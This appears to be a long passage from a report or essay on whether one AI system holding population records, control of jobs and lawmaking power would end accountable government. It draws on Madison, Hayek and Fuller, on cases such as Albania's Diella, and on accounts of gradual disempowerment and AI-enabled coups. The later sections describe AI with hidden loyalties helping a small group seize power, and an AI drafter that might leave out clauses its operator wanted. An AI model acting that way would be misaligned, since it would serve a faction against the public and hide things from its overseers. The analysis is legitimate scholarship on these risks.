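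In January 2026 the UAE government was still developing this system (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The country has updated 90% of its federal legislation, but Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* describes that work as the reason for developing the AI, so it isn't evidence of what the AI can do. Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that authority must "always remain firmly human". That authority belongs mainly to the cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates. The Federal National Council can discuss bills and propose amendments but can't block them, so faster drafting would mostly help people who already face little opposition.

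### When software applies the rule

Some governments write rules in code as well as in words. French officials began OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits, in 2011. With such code, a legislature can run a bill on everybody's records before voting and see how many people would lose money.

Programmers have to settle questions that the text of a law leaves open. Suppose a rule gives a warehouse packer a bonus if she beats a target of 60 boxes an hour over an eight-hour shift. She packs 260 boxes in four hours, then goes home sick. If the code divides by the hours she worked, she packed 65 an hour and earns the bonus. If it compares her total with the full-shift target of 480, she doesn't. Parliament never voted on which calculation to use, and the programmer may not have noticed making a choice.

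In a 2008 article, the American law professor Danielle Citron described how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Colorado's legislature hadn't changed the law, but the people affected were treated as if it had. Officials could eventually correct the code because they had a separate text to compare it with. If the single system's code were the only version of the law, any rule in it would be law, even one added by mistake.

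### Setting rates and thresholds

Legislatures have used formulas to set some rates for decades. Until the 1970s, Congress voted on each increase in Social Security pensions. In 1972 it passed a law that tied the increases to consumer prices from 1975, so officials now calculate them with a formula.

Legislatures also sometimes set only an aim. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses. The bank makes real decisions, but the nine members of its rate-setting committee publish their votes, and members of Parliament question them. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. An AI system could also publish a letter, but it would be harder to ensure that Parliament could replace the people responsible or take back the power.

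Some constitutions limit how much rule-making power a legislature can delegate. Germany's Basic Law requires the delegating statute to define the content, purpose and scope of the power, and permits delegation only to federal ministers, the federal government or state governments. A statute telling an AI system to make work "fair and productive" would probably fail both requirements.

### Albania's minister and the power to enact

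Albania's AI system Diella has a job in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, not in lawmaking. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a virtual minister and said that procurement decisions would pass to it step by step, according to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025). El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama has also said the government isn't delegating final decisions to Diella.

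El País also reports that prosecutors put two of Diella's designers, the head of the state's digital agency and her deputy, under house arrest in a corruption case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. Nobody has shown that Diella was involved. But the people who build such a system may have cousins and friends to favour, even if, as Rama says, the technology has none.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the decrees that made Rama responsible for Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges regarded Diella as a data-processing tool without legal personality, not as a minister. They held that AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace the powers the law gives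 to officials, and that the official who holds a power is always responsible for its use.

This is the clearest judicial statement so far on who would be the legislator, but the court rejected the case mainly because the decrees weren't general rules and the members lacked standing. It didn't examine how much work Diella does in a real tender. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

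The court's answer depends on who legally holds the power. Thomas Hobbes offered a more practical test in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that the legislator is the person by whose authority the laws continue to be laws, whoever first made them. Suppose the single system enacted 400 rules a day and parliament could repeal any of them. Spending ten minutes on each rule would take parliament about 67 hours a day. Parliament would be the legislator for the few rules it had time to consider, and only in name for the rest. If only the operator could repeal the rules, the operator would be the legislator.

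### Fuller's eight requirements

The rule of law means government through public, general and stable rules that also bind those who govern. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller divided this idea into eight requirements, each matching one way that an imaginary king, Rex, fails when he tries to make law. The table applies these requirements to two versions of the packer's pay rule.

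| Fuller's requirement | If the rule changes every night | If the rule differs for each packer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Met, if it covers all packers | Doubtful |
| Published | Met, if packers can read it before their shift | Each may see only her own |
| Not retroactive | Met, if it applies from the next shift | Same |
| Clear | Can be met | Can be met |
| Free of contradictions | Harder, since each change must fit every other rule | Harder, if two packers share a machine |
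| Possible to obey | Can be met | Possibly easier than with one target for all |
| Stable | Not met | Depends how often it changes |
| Applied as written | Hard to check | Harder still |

Fuller thought a government could fall somewhat short on several of these and still have law, but if it failed completely on any one, it would have no legal system. His reason was that law involves a kind of bargain in which citizens follow the announced rules and the government, in return, judges them only by those rules.

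People need more stable rules when their decisions last longer. On one motorway outside Washington, D.C., an algorithm changes the toll every six minutes during rush hour. Drivers see the price on a sign before they enter, so they can decide whether to pay it. But the packer signs a year's lease expecting a certain wage, and reading the new pay rule every morning wouldn't help her pay the rent. In Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, Dubai lawyer Marie Chowdhry expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes if the UAE carries out its plan. Large companies could use software to keep up, but workers and small shops might struggle.

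The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a government could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements and still do great evil. For example, a stable, published and clear law could forbid all petitions. Meeting the requirements would at least mean that the packer could learn of the ban before she wrote a petition.

### The case for a law of one's own

Supporters of tailored law, including Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), argue that legislators treat people alike mainly because they used to lack the information to treat them differently. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100, is easy to follow but too strict for some drivers and too lax for others. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", can fit every case, but drivers may learn what it required only when a judge decides.

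Casey and Niblett expect prediction software to remove the trade-off between the certainty of a rule and a standard's flexibility to suit the circumstances. The legislature would state an aim, such as the right balance between safety and travel time. The software would then predict which speed serves that aim for a particular driver, road and weather, and show it on the dashboard. They call such an instruction a microdirective, and regard the traffic light as a simple precursor.

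Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat extend the argument across the law in *Personalized Law* (2021). They consider tailoring speed limits, minimum ages for drinking and for driving, and consumer protections to each person. To illustrate the consumer case with invented numbers, suppose a right to cancel a purchase costs the seller 5 per customer, and that three of ten customers value it at 12 and the other seven at 1. Giving all ten the right costs 50 and yields 43, a loss of 7. Giving it only to the three who value it most costs 15 and yields 36, a gain of 21.

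Tailoring could help the packer too. Her lifting limit could reflect her bad back, while a uniform limit might be too high for her and too low for a stronger colleague. But her employer might then prefer to hire stronger people. The software would also need her medical file. And people would have a reason to appear weaker or less experienced than they are if it got them better terms.

Ben-Shahar and Porat can reply to Fuller that tailored law is still general. A progressive income tax charges people different amounts under one formula, and a personal speed limit could come from one formula with more inputs. This is a good reply if the formula is public and uses only relevant facts. But with enough inputs, a formula can pick out a single person. Using the frequencies from the record-linkage example, a rule for women with a particular birth date and postcode would apply to 0.2 people on average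 in a country of 40 million adults. If the packer fits that description, she is probably the only person the rule covers.

American courts have dealt with a cruder kind of law aimed at particular people. In 1943 Congress barred paying salaries to three named federal employees whom a committee considered subversive. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) because the Constitution forbids legislatures to punish particular people without a trial. A law that used a formula to single people out, without naming them, would be harder to challenge.

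General rules also give people something to oppose together. Justice Robert Jackson argued in 1949 that officials who must impose a bad rule on everyone will face political retribution, but can avoid it if they are allowed to impose the rule on only a few people. Forty of the packer's colleagues signed her petition because the new pay rule applied to them as well. If each worker had her own pay rule, many might not know whether the packer's was worse than theirs.

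### Could the system ever break the law?

An AI system that can change the rules others judge it by can avoid ever breaking them, because it can first change any rule that forbids what it plans to do. It would break the law only if it failed to do so, and if it could also change the law retroactively, it could make that act lawful afterwards.

Hobbes drew the same conclusion about kings. A sovereign who can repeal the laws isn't bound by them, he wrote, "for he is free that can be free when he will".

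In March 1933 the German Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet enact laws that departed from the constitution. At the end of June 1934 Hitler had scores of people murdered, including rivals within his own movement. On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-sentence law declaring the killings legal.

Britain has the rule of law even though its Parliament can repeal any law, because Parliament's power is checked. Its hundreds of members must vote in public, can lose their seats and have to live under the laws they pass. Judges whom they don't command decide what those laws mean. The single system could change a rule overnight and then interpret and apply the new rule itself.

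A constitution could put some rules beyond the system's reach, but a ban on amending them may not be enough. Suppose Article 1 protects petitions and Article 2 forbids anyone to amend Article 1. Unless Article 2 also protects itself, the system could repeal it and then repeal Article 1. Even if both articles stay in place, the system could narrow Article 1 by counting only documents with an approved sponsor as petitions. So the power to interpret the protected rules has to lie outside the system as well.

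The circularity argument affects courts more than other forums. Accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require a breach of the law, since a parliament can remove a minister for a lawful decision that it considers cruel or stupid. Parliament could still do so despite the circularity, provided that the system can't also change the rule that gives parliament this power.

### Officials already write most of the law

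A sceptic might reply that elected politicians stopped writing the law themselves long ago. Congress passes a few hundred acts every two years, while agencies issue thousands of regulations, and even the acts are written largely by staff, officials and lobbyists. If voters accept this, it is hard to see why a draft from software should trouble them more than one from a civil servant they have never met.

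The reply works for drafting only if somebody else has the authority and time to reject the draft, and if a forum can ask the people involved how they reached it. A civil servant can testify about who asked for a clause. An AI's account of its reasoning may not match how it produced the text, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note, and the text may also reflect values that its developer chose. They propose requiring an outside audit or prior authorisation for AI systems that draft legally operative text. The reply fails for enacting, because a civil servant who drafts a regulation usually can't also bring it into force, enforce it and hear the appeal.

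Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a more hopeful case in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). Legislators often lack the staff to write detailed laws, so they leave the details to the executive or rely on lobbyists. AI could help them write those details themselves and check what others have written. This would move power towards the legislature, the opposite of what critics of AI lawmaking fear.

AI tools already help with some legislative work. In Estonia, a member of the public built one that found a flaw in legislation on gambling taxes. Stokel-Walker reports that the flaw let online casinos avoid tax, at a cost of about €2 million a month, and that the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, so staff can compare them faster, and to spot attempts to obstruct a bill.

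Taiwan used AI to help citizens propose a law. In 2024 it brought together 447 randomly selected people in 44 online groups to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated celebrities, and software combined their proposals the same day. The legislature then passed a law with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The fall may also have had other causes, and one of those colleagues, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's digital minister at the time. The AI helped combine the citizens' proposals, but it did not make them or pass the law.

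All these tools worked for people who could disagree with the government. The Estonian needed access to the text, a model that the government didn't control, and a parliament able to fix the mistake. If the single system drafted and checked the law, it would probably miss its own errors. It might also not report a clause that the operator wanted, such as the one that would get the packer dismissed.

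## Why might all the powers together be worse than each alone?

If the single system made "conduct that disrupts a workplace" a ground for dismissal, the packer could still hope that another warehouse would hire her. If her trouble were a vindictive employer, she could hope that a court would reinstate her. Either way, she would be relying on somebody who doesn't take orders from the person harming her. The argument against giving one operator every power is that it would leave her nobody like that. It has five premises:

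1. Accountable government needs people who can learn what the government does, oppose it without losing their living, and appeal to rules that it can't rewrite at will.
2. An operator with complete records can identify its opponents and decide what everyone else gets to know.
3. An operator that controls work can take away its opponents' living.
4. An operator that controls the law can remove the standard by which others would judge it.
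5. When separate bodies hold these powers, each can help repair the damage another does. When one operator holds them all, no independent body remains to restore anything.

If all five are true, the operator would answer to nobody, even if it behaved well. A kind operator might give the packer her job back, but nobody could force it to.

The first and last premises are in some tension. If accountable government needs all three conditions, losing any one of them ends it, and an operator with every power is no worse than an operator with one. The combination is worse only because it prevents repair. In an invented example, each condition still standing gives people an independent 30% chance each year of winning back a lost one. If they have lost one condition, they have a 51% chance of recovering it within a year and a 97% chance within five. If they have lost two, they have an 83% chance of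 recovering at least one within five years. If they have lost all three, they have no chance of recovering any, however long they wait. This example shows why the fifth premise matters most.

### Madison on powers in the same hands

The fifth premise is an old one. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu warned that a ruler who both made and carried out the laws might make tyrannical laws to carry them out tyrannically. James Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". He applied this definition whether one person or many held the powers, and even if the holders were elected.

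Madison was defending the proposed American constitution against critics who thought it mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers too much, so he had to explain how much mixing was acceptable. He pointed out that the British king could veto laws and appoint judges, but couldn't make a law alone or try a case himself. None of the American states kept the three powers fully separate either. He concluded that liberty is lost when whoever holds the whole power of one department also holds the whole power of another.

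An AI system that forecast tax revenue for parliament and scheduled hearings for the courts would pass this test, but one that enacted the packer's pay rule, applied it and heard her appeal would fail. The test is hard to apply to the many possible uses in between. For example, a parliament might keep its formal power to reject the system's rules but never have time to read them.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison regarded elections as the main control on government, but thought experience had shown that other precautions were needed too. He argued that a written division of powers isn't enough. Each department also needs "a will of its own", and the people in it need personal motives to resist the other departments. If the tax office, the labour ministry and the courts all ran copies of one AI model for one operator, they would be legally separate but would lack that independence.

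Madison also thought that judges would be independent in name only if the legislature controlled their pay. Alexander Hamilton gave the general reason in *The Federalist 79* (1788), when explaining why the Constitution forbids Congress to cut a sitting judge's salary: "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." The single system would set the judge's pay as well as the packer's. It could therefore influence the courts through its power over jobs, even if it could not change the law.

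### Could one system be easier to inspect?

Linked records can help the operator find its opponents, as they helped the police in Moscow, but the operator could also limit what others find out. A journalist who wanted to know whether the new pay rule had hurt older packers would need wage records, and the operator could refuse to release them, publish only a national average or change the entries. Economists could measure the harm to Venezuelans who signed a petition because they could match a list of voters to a household survey, but the operator could withhold both the list and the survey.

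Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), made a similar point about propaganda. When several groups compete to persuade people, one may correct another's false claims. But when one authority controls every source of information for long enough, he argued, even intelligent and independent people can't completely escape its influence. He based this on the dictatorships of his time and didn't measure the effect.

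One objection is that a central system could be easier to inspect than many small ones. To learn how a country sets pay today, an auditor would have to visit thousands of employers and ask managers to remember why they gave raises. A single system could log every decision in one place. The auditor could also rerun the packer's case with a different age to see whether the packer's pay changed, which isn't possible when a foreman makes the decision.

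Sania and colleagues' June 2026 comparison is relevant to this objection because the AI systems they examined ranged from highly centralised to very scattered.

| System | Country and type of regime | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Recording number plates |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in public places |
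| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Selecting welfare applications for investigation |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying people in Gaza as military targets |
| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Recognising faces on the Moscow metro |
| IJOP | China, closed autocracy | Flagging people in Xinjiang to the police |

The three researchers used public sources, including audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through testing to its current state, and looked for features that helped a government monopolise coercion, weaken oversight, keep safeguards that exist only for show, control information, punish people in advance and exclude minorities. They expected these features to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in different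 combinations.

Sania and colleagues call a system more centralised if the executive has more control over it and it draws on more sources of data. IJOP and Sfera were the most centralised. The researchers argue that fewer bodies can veto or restrict such systems. For example, Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence work from its restrictions. Even a complete log of Sfera's searches would do little to help a protester if no court or journalist could read it.

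But spreading a system across many users creates other problems. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the businesses, residents' associations and private citizens who use them own the data the cameras collect. Informal sharing with the police lets federal agencies get around state laws. Officers have to record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often so vague that audits are ineffective. Flock itself can't detect abuse by its users, and because no single body runs the whole network, it is hard to regulate or dismantle. Investigators have even published more about the technology behind IJOP than about Flock's.

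This supports part of the objection, since dividing a system among thousands of users doesn't make it accountable. An outsider's ability to inspect the system and stop it seems to matter more. SlimmeCheck belonged to a single city department, but Amsterdam let outsiders examine it, and it was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled.

Six cases can't establish a general rule, especially since Sania and colleagues could choose only systems with enough public information in English. None of the six combined population records with control over pay and the power to change the law. The study is therefore better evidence about centralising one function than about combining several.

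### Private employers have power too

Hayek thought that economic control would always extend beyond the economy, because people need material means for everything else they want to do. The packer needs paper to print her petition, a room to meet her colleagues in and a train ticket to see her member of parliament. If one seller refuses her, she can go to another. But an authority that ran the whole economy would be, in Hayek's words, "the most powerful monopolist conceivable". He argued that a poor man from a small minority is freer if other members own businesses and can hire him than if he owns a nominal share of everything and the state decides who works.

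In the 1961 essay *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman argued that competitive markets separate economic power from political power, so that each can offset the other. His 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom* gave the Hollywood blacklist as an example. In 1947 the big film studios agreed not to employ suspected communists, but some producers secretly bought scripts from blacklisted writers because the scripts were good. One of these writers, Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award in 1957 under the name Robert Rich. Trumbo might have sold nothing if there had been only one buyer.

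The example also shows a weakness in Friedman's argument, because private companies ran the blacklist, and it ended many careers. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that many employers already rule their workers like small dictatorships. These employers give orders backed by punishments, sometimes about what workers do outside work, and the workers have no right to demand an explanation. She doesn't think being able to quit solves the problem, since Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also wants workers to have a say in how firms are run, as in Germany, where employees elect some board members of large companies.

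AI could strengthen this kind of private power even without a state system. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, predict that it may further concentrate wealth and power and leave only the façade of democracy.

Hayek had already answered a version of this objection. The political scientist Benjamin Lippincott had claimed that a central planning board would have no more power than private boards of directors have together. Hayek replied that nobody can use all the directors' power at once unless the directors combine. If a thousand firms each employ a thousand people, each firm can dismiss at most a thousand, and none can stop the others from hiring them. A planner who took over all the firms could shut a person out of a million jobs, which no single firm could do before.

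This answers Lippincott well but Anderson only partly, because a worker who can't afford to quit may have to obey even if a thousand other firms exist. Her argument makes the third premise more plausible, since losing a job frightens people even when they could find another. It also means dividing power among private employers isn't enough to protect the packer.

### Elected governments already run large parts of the economy

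Another objection to the third premise is that many democratic governments have great economic power and remain accountable. Finland's government spends more than half of national income, yet Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives it 100 points out of 100. Singapore has one of the world's freest economies by the usual measures but scores only about half as many.

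Friedman thought that a largely free market was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, so neither country contradicts him. Finland taxes heavily, but Finns can choose their jobs, and most work for private employers. A country with a lot of political freedom and a state-run economy would contradict him. In 2010, Robert Lawson and J. R. Clark looked for such cases in data on up to 123 countries from 1970 onwards. They found relatively few countries with high political freedom and low economic freedom, and the number was falling.

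The data are weaker evidence than they appear. The index of economic freedom is partly based on independent courts and secure legal rights, which politically free countries tend to have anyway, so part of the relationship is built into the measure. The data still support a warning about extreme cases, because no country with Soviet-style planning has been politically free. They provide much less reason to worry about high taxes.

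Wartime Britain is harder to reconcile with the third premise. From 1940 the minister of labour could order adults into whatever work he chose, and the government rationed food and allocated raw materials. But members of parliament still forced a no-confidence vote on Winston Churchill in July 1942, which he won 475 to 25, and voters removed him in 1945. Hayek himself wrote that the war had led Britain to only "a very moderate approach to totalitarianism".

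Hayek also thought that a democratic leader who tried to plan the economy would soon have to choose between becoming a dictator and giving up the plan. The Labour government brought back the power to direct workers in 1947, rarely used it, let it lapse in 1950 and lost office the next year. These events fit his prediction, but so would many other outcomes. *The Freedom of the Prices* (Makovi, 2016) describes a continuing debate over whether Hayek's book opposed only command socialism or the welfare state as well. The book accepts protection from severe hardship as a policy goal. The third premise relies only on the book's warning about full control of the economy.

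The British case shows that control of work doesn't end accountable government by itself, since parliament could still remove the minister who had the power to send a man down a coal mine. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions, such as collecting a tax from every worker. Despotic power is the ability to act without negotiating with anybody outside the ruling group. Modern democracies have much more infrastructural power than a medieval king had, and much less despotic power. The single system would greatly increase infrastructural power. The argument is that it would also produce despotic power, by weakening everyone with whom the operator might otherwise have to negotiate.

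Elections alone wouldn't necessarily prevent this. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson's complaint that Virginia's elected legislature had gathered all the powers of government. Jefferson called this despotism and thought its 173 members would be as oppressive as a single despot.

### Do rights survive if the law doesn't change?

The fourth premise relies on the circularity argument, that an operator that can rewrite the law can always make its own conduct lawful. Hayek had the same concern about planning. If a statute allows a board to do whatever it pleases, everything the board does is legal, but nobody can predict how it will use its power.

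He also described a way to get around legal rights without changing them. Some central European governments had laws protecting national minorities but used economic policy against those minorities. If most of the owners in an industry belonged to one minority, a measure against the industry hurt the minority without breaking the letter of the law. The single system could likewise leave the packer's right to petition intact but lower the bonus at her warehouse, citing weak demand.

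Hayek found a similar weakness in a declaration of rights by the novelist H. G. Wells, a supporter of planning. Wells proposed that people should be free to choose among the jobs open to them, but didn't say who would decide which jobs were open. The single system would make that decision in the packer's country.

Even without a statute, people could judge their government by religion, custom or international human-rights law, which the operator couldn't repeal. Such standards can sustain opposition, but the packer would still need a court or some other body to get her job back.

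### The packer's case in four versions

Suppose the operator wants to punish the packer for her petition. In each of the first three versions, the operator has only one of the powers, and independent bodies hold the others.

If the operator controls only the records, it knows that she and forty colleagues signed. It can leak her medical file and withhold the wage data that would best support her complaint. But it can't dismiss her, so she and her colleagues can safely compare their own payslips and give them to a newspaper. A court can order the operator to release the official figures.

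If the operator controls only jobs, it can dismiss her and block her from every other registered job, so she can no longer escape by finding another employer. But it has to learn about the petition from somebody and give a reason for dismissing her that existing law allows. She can sue, and her lawyer can use independent records to show that signers lost their jobs more often than other packers.

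An operator that controls only the laws can ban petitions or make signing one a ground for dismissal. A warehouse worker who signs one then has no legal protection, but the operator doesn't know who has signed, and the warehouse may keep her because she is good at her job. She and her colleagues can organise in private, and they can afford to campaign for the old law because the operator doesn't control their wages.

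| What the operator controls | Remedy she loses | Who could help restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Privacy and official evidence | A court, or colleagues with secure jobs |
| Jobs | Another employer | A court with access to independent records |
| Law | A legal claim | Colleagues who can organise in private and still earn a living |
| All three | All of the above | Nobody independent of the operator |

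Each power the operator gains weakens the remedies against the others. Suppose it starts with control over jobs and then gets the records. It can now dismiss only the forty-one people who signed, and give each of them a different excuse, such as a low packing rate or too many sick days. The court can still reinstate them, but the pattern that would prove their case is in files the operator controls. If the operator then gains control of the law, it can dismiss them without an excuse.

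In the last version, the packer goes to court and learns that her dismissal was lawful under a rule the system adopted the night before. She asks for her file, and it shows a packing rate she doesn't recognise. The same system assigns every job she applies for. A colleague who would like to testify for her also has a job and a file in the system.

### Would nobody be left?

The company town of Pullman, near Chicago, shows how much an outside authority can matter. The Pullman company made railway cars and owned its workers' houses. During a depression in 1893 and 1894, it cut wages by about a quarter without reducing rents. Workers sent a committee to complain, and the company soon laid off three of its members, though it denied any connection. The workers went on strike and lost after the federal government sent in troops. But in 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell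 the houses because its charter didn't allow it to own a town. The court could do this because Pullman, though it could dismiss and evict its workers, couldn't rewrite its own charter or command the judges.

East Germany came closer to having one operator for a whole country. The ruling party controlled the courts and the legislature, the state employed most workers, and by 1989 the secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and many more informers. People who applied to emigrate often lost their jobs. For forty years citizens had no reliable way to hold the party to account, which supports the argument. But in 1989 the government fell within months, after Hungary opened its border, huge crowds protested and the Soviet Union declined to intervene.

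East Germany's control was also incomplete. The Protestant churches gave dissidents a place to meet and sometimes a job. In May 1989 opposition groups watched the counting in local elections and found evidence that officials had falsified the results. The fifth premise assumes that the single system would leave no such gaps. That assumption may be too strong, since people would still talk in private, work for cash and trust one another. But a system that recorded meetings and assigned every job would leave fewer gaps than the East German police did.

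A government that answers to nobody now might still be made answerable later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegating authority to AI from permanent disempowerment. People who delegate may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost every realistic way to regain control, and showing that requires separate evidence. The five premises establish at most that no official remedy would remain inside the country. They don't rule out a revolt, foreign pressure or a split among the people who command the system.

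The argument leaves out military power. In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), a later work, Mann divides power into ideological, economic, military and political power, and argues that no one source always determines the rest. The single system would hold most of the economic power through commerce and jobs, much of the political power through records and law, and some ideological power through its control over what people can find out. As described, it would not have an army. If soldiers and police could still refuse the operator's orders, the operator would have to answer to them in practice, though they might be no more willing than the operator to answer to the packer.

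## Would a government with such a system still need its people's cooperation?

A government needs soldiers, workers to produce what it spends, taxpayers to hand over part of their income, and officials to carry out its decisions. These people can stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate, so even a dictator who answers to no court has to keep enough of them willing. According to the dependence argument, this need has restrained governments for centuries, and AI could end it by doing the work of all four groups.

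### Workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled. But as many as 12 million people went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Refusal doesn't always protect accountable government, though. It had also helped Kapp take power, because army commanders had refused orders to fire on the rebels.

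In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Members got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

Taxpayers usually influence governments more slowly. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then had to summon it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with Scotland. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend the vote.

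Automation could weaken each of the ways people refuse to cooperate with a government. If robots can pack orders, warehouse workers can walk out without delaying a parcel. If a few AI companies pay most of the tax, millions of people can withhold theirs and barely affect the budget. An official told to stop a family's benefits can delay, leak the order or demand it in writing, but software that works as its operator intends will stop the payments. And a government that uses AI to watch crowds and fly drones depends on the loyalty of fewer police officers and soldiers.

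Governments would also have good reasons for these changes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials that humans could control wouldn't take bribes or build their own power bases, and public services might improve. Citizens could therefore welcome each change, even though each would slightly reduce their leverage over the government.

A government with such a system would still need some people's cooperation, because data centres need electricity, chips and repairs, and the people who supply them can refuse. But these suppliers could be far fewer than today's workers, and their interests might be very different from those of today's workers.

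### The price of a general strike

An example invented for this report shows how much leverage workers could lose. Suppose a general strike reduces a year's national income by labour's share of that income multiplied by the fraction of the year the strike lasts. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, according to figures used by Kulveit and colleagues. At that share, a three-month strike costs 0.60 × 3/12, or 15% of a year's income. If human labour's share were only 4%, the same strike would cost 1%.

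Suppose meeting the strikers' demands would cost 5%. Giving in would then cost much less than a strike in the first case and five times as much as a strike in the second.

| Labour's share of income | Cost of a three-month strike | Strike needed to cost 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 1 month |
| 20% | 5% | 3 months |
| 4% | 1% | 15 months |

In the last row, people would have to go without wages for over a year to do as much damage as workers can now do in a month.

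The example assumes that the government cares only about money, believes the threat and pays each cost once. If the concession cost 5% every year and the strike could happen only once, the government might refuse even if labour's share were 60%.

Output also wouldn't fall in proportion to labour's share. Most machines today stand idle without people, so a complete general strike would probably cut output by more than 15%. Even in a highly automated economy, a few people might do work that everything else needs. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers, fewer than one in 3,000 American workers, closed ports on the east and Gulf coasts. Within three days they had won a 62% pay rise over six years. If the remaining human workers included every engineer at the power stations, they could cut output by far more than 1%. The dependence argument therefore requires not only a low labour share but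 also the automation of jobs that other work depends on.

### Drift, neglect and seizure

Writers who accept the argument give different accounts of how people would lose power. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, it can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. As people earn less, they spend less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Companies that grew rich through automation can then lobby for laws that favour more of it.

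People might stay comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to meet their basic needs. The paper supports both possibilities with arguments and historical comparisons but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put more weight on the incentives of those in charge. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Once AI brings in the money, a government gets no financial return on a school. Teachers won't stay employed if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools, even if parents always prefer a human teacher. A state that taxed AI companies to support its people might also fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine argue that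 none of this is inevitable.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster and more deliberate threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who plan a coup have usually needed many accomplices, any of whom might refuse or report them. A leader with enough AI systems could do without most of those accomplices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI that openly serves one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most capable systems.

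*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. It also says that mature democracies almost never have coups, so this account predicts a kind of event that has rarely happened in the countries where it would matter most.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar |
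|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Competition, without a plan | Powerful people and bodies follow their incentives | A small group seizes power |
| Work that AI must take over | Most work in the economy, culture and government | Most work that produces taxes and profits | The work of soldiers, police and key officials |
| Who gains power | Possibly no human | Owners of AI, and the states that tax them | The group that seized it |

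The coup account requires the least automation. An army could rely on drones while people still baked the bread and ran the trains, but a general strike might defeat the new rulers, as one helped to defeat Kapp. If most other work had also been automated, a strike would have little effect. A coup would therefore be hardest to resist after the changes that the other two accounts describe.

The single system fits the accounts of neglect and seizure more easily than the account of drift, because in those two accounts the people in charge get what they want. In the account of drift, even the operator might come to approve decisions it no longer understood.

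### Elections that decide very little

Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, has since described how elections could survive without having much effect. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she said she didn't expect countries such as the United States to take away the vote. She imagined that small groups within the parties would still choose the candidates, but with AI biased towards the technology companies running it. Nobody would have a job, so the candidate who promised the best state handouts would win. Voters would be getting richer and go along with this, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment and influenced what people believed.

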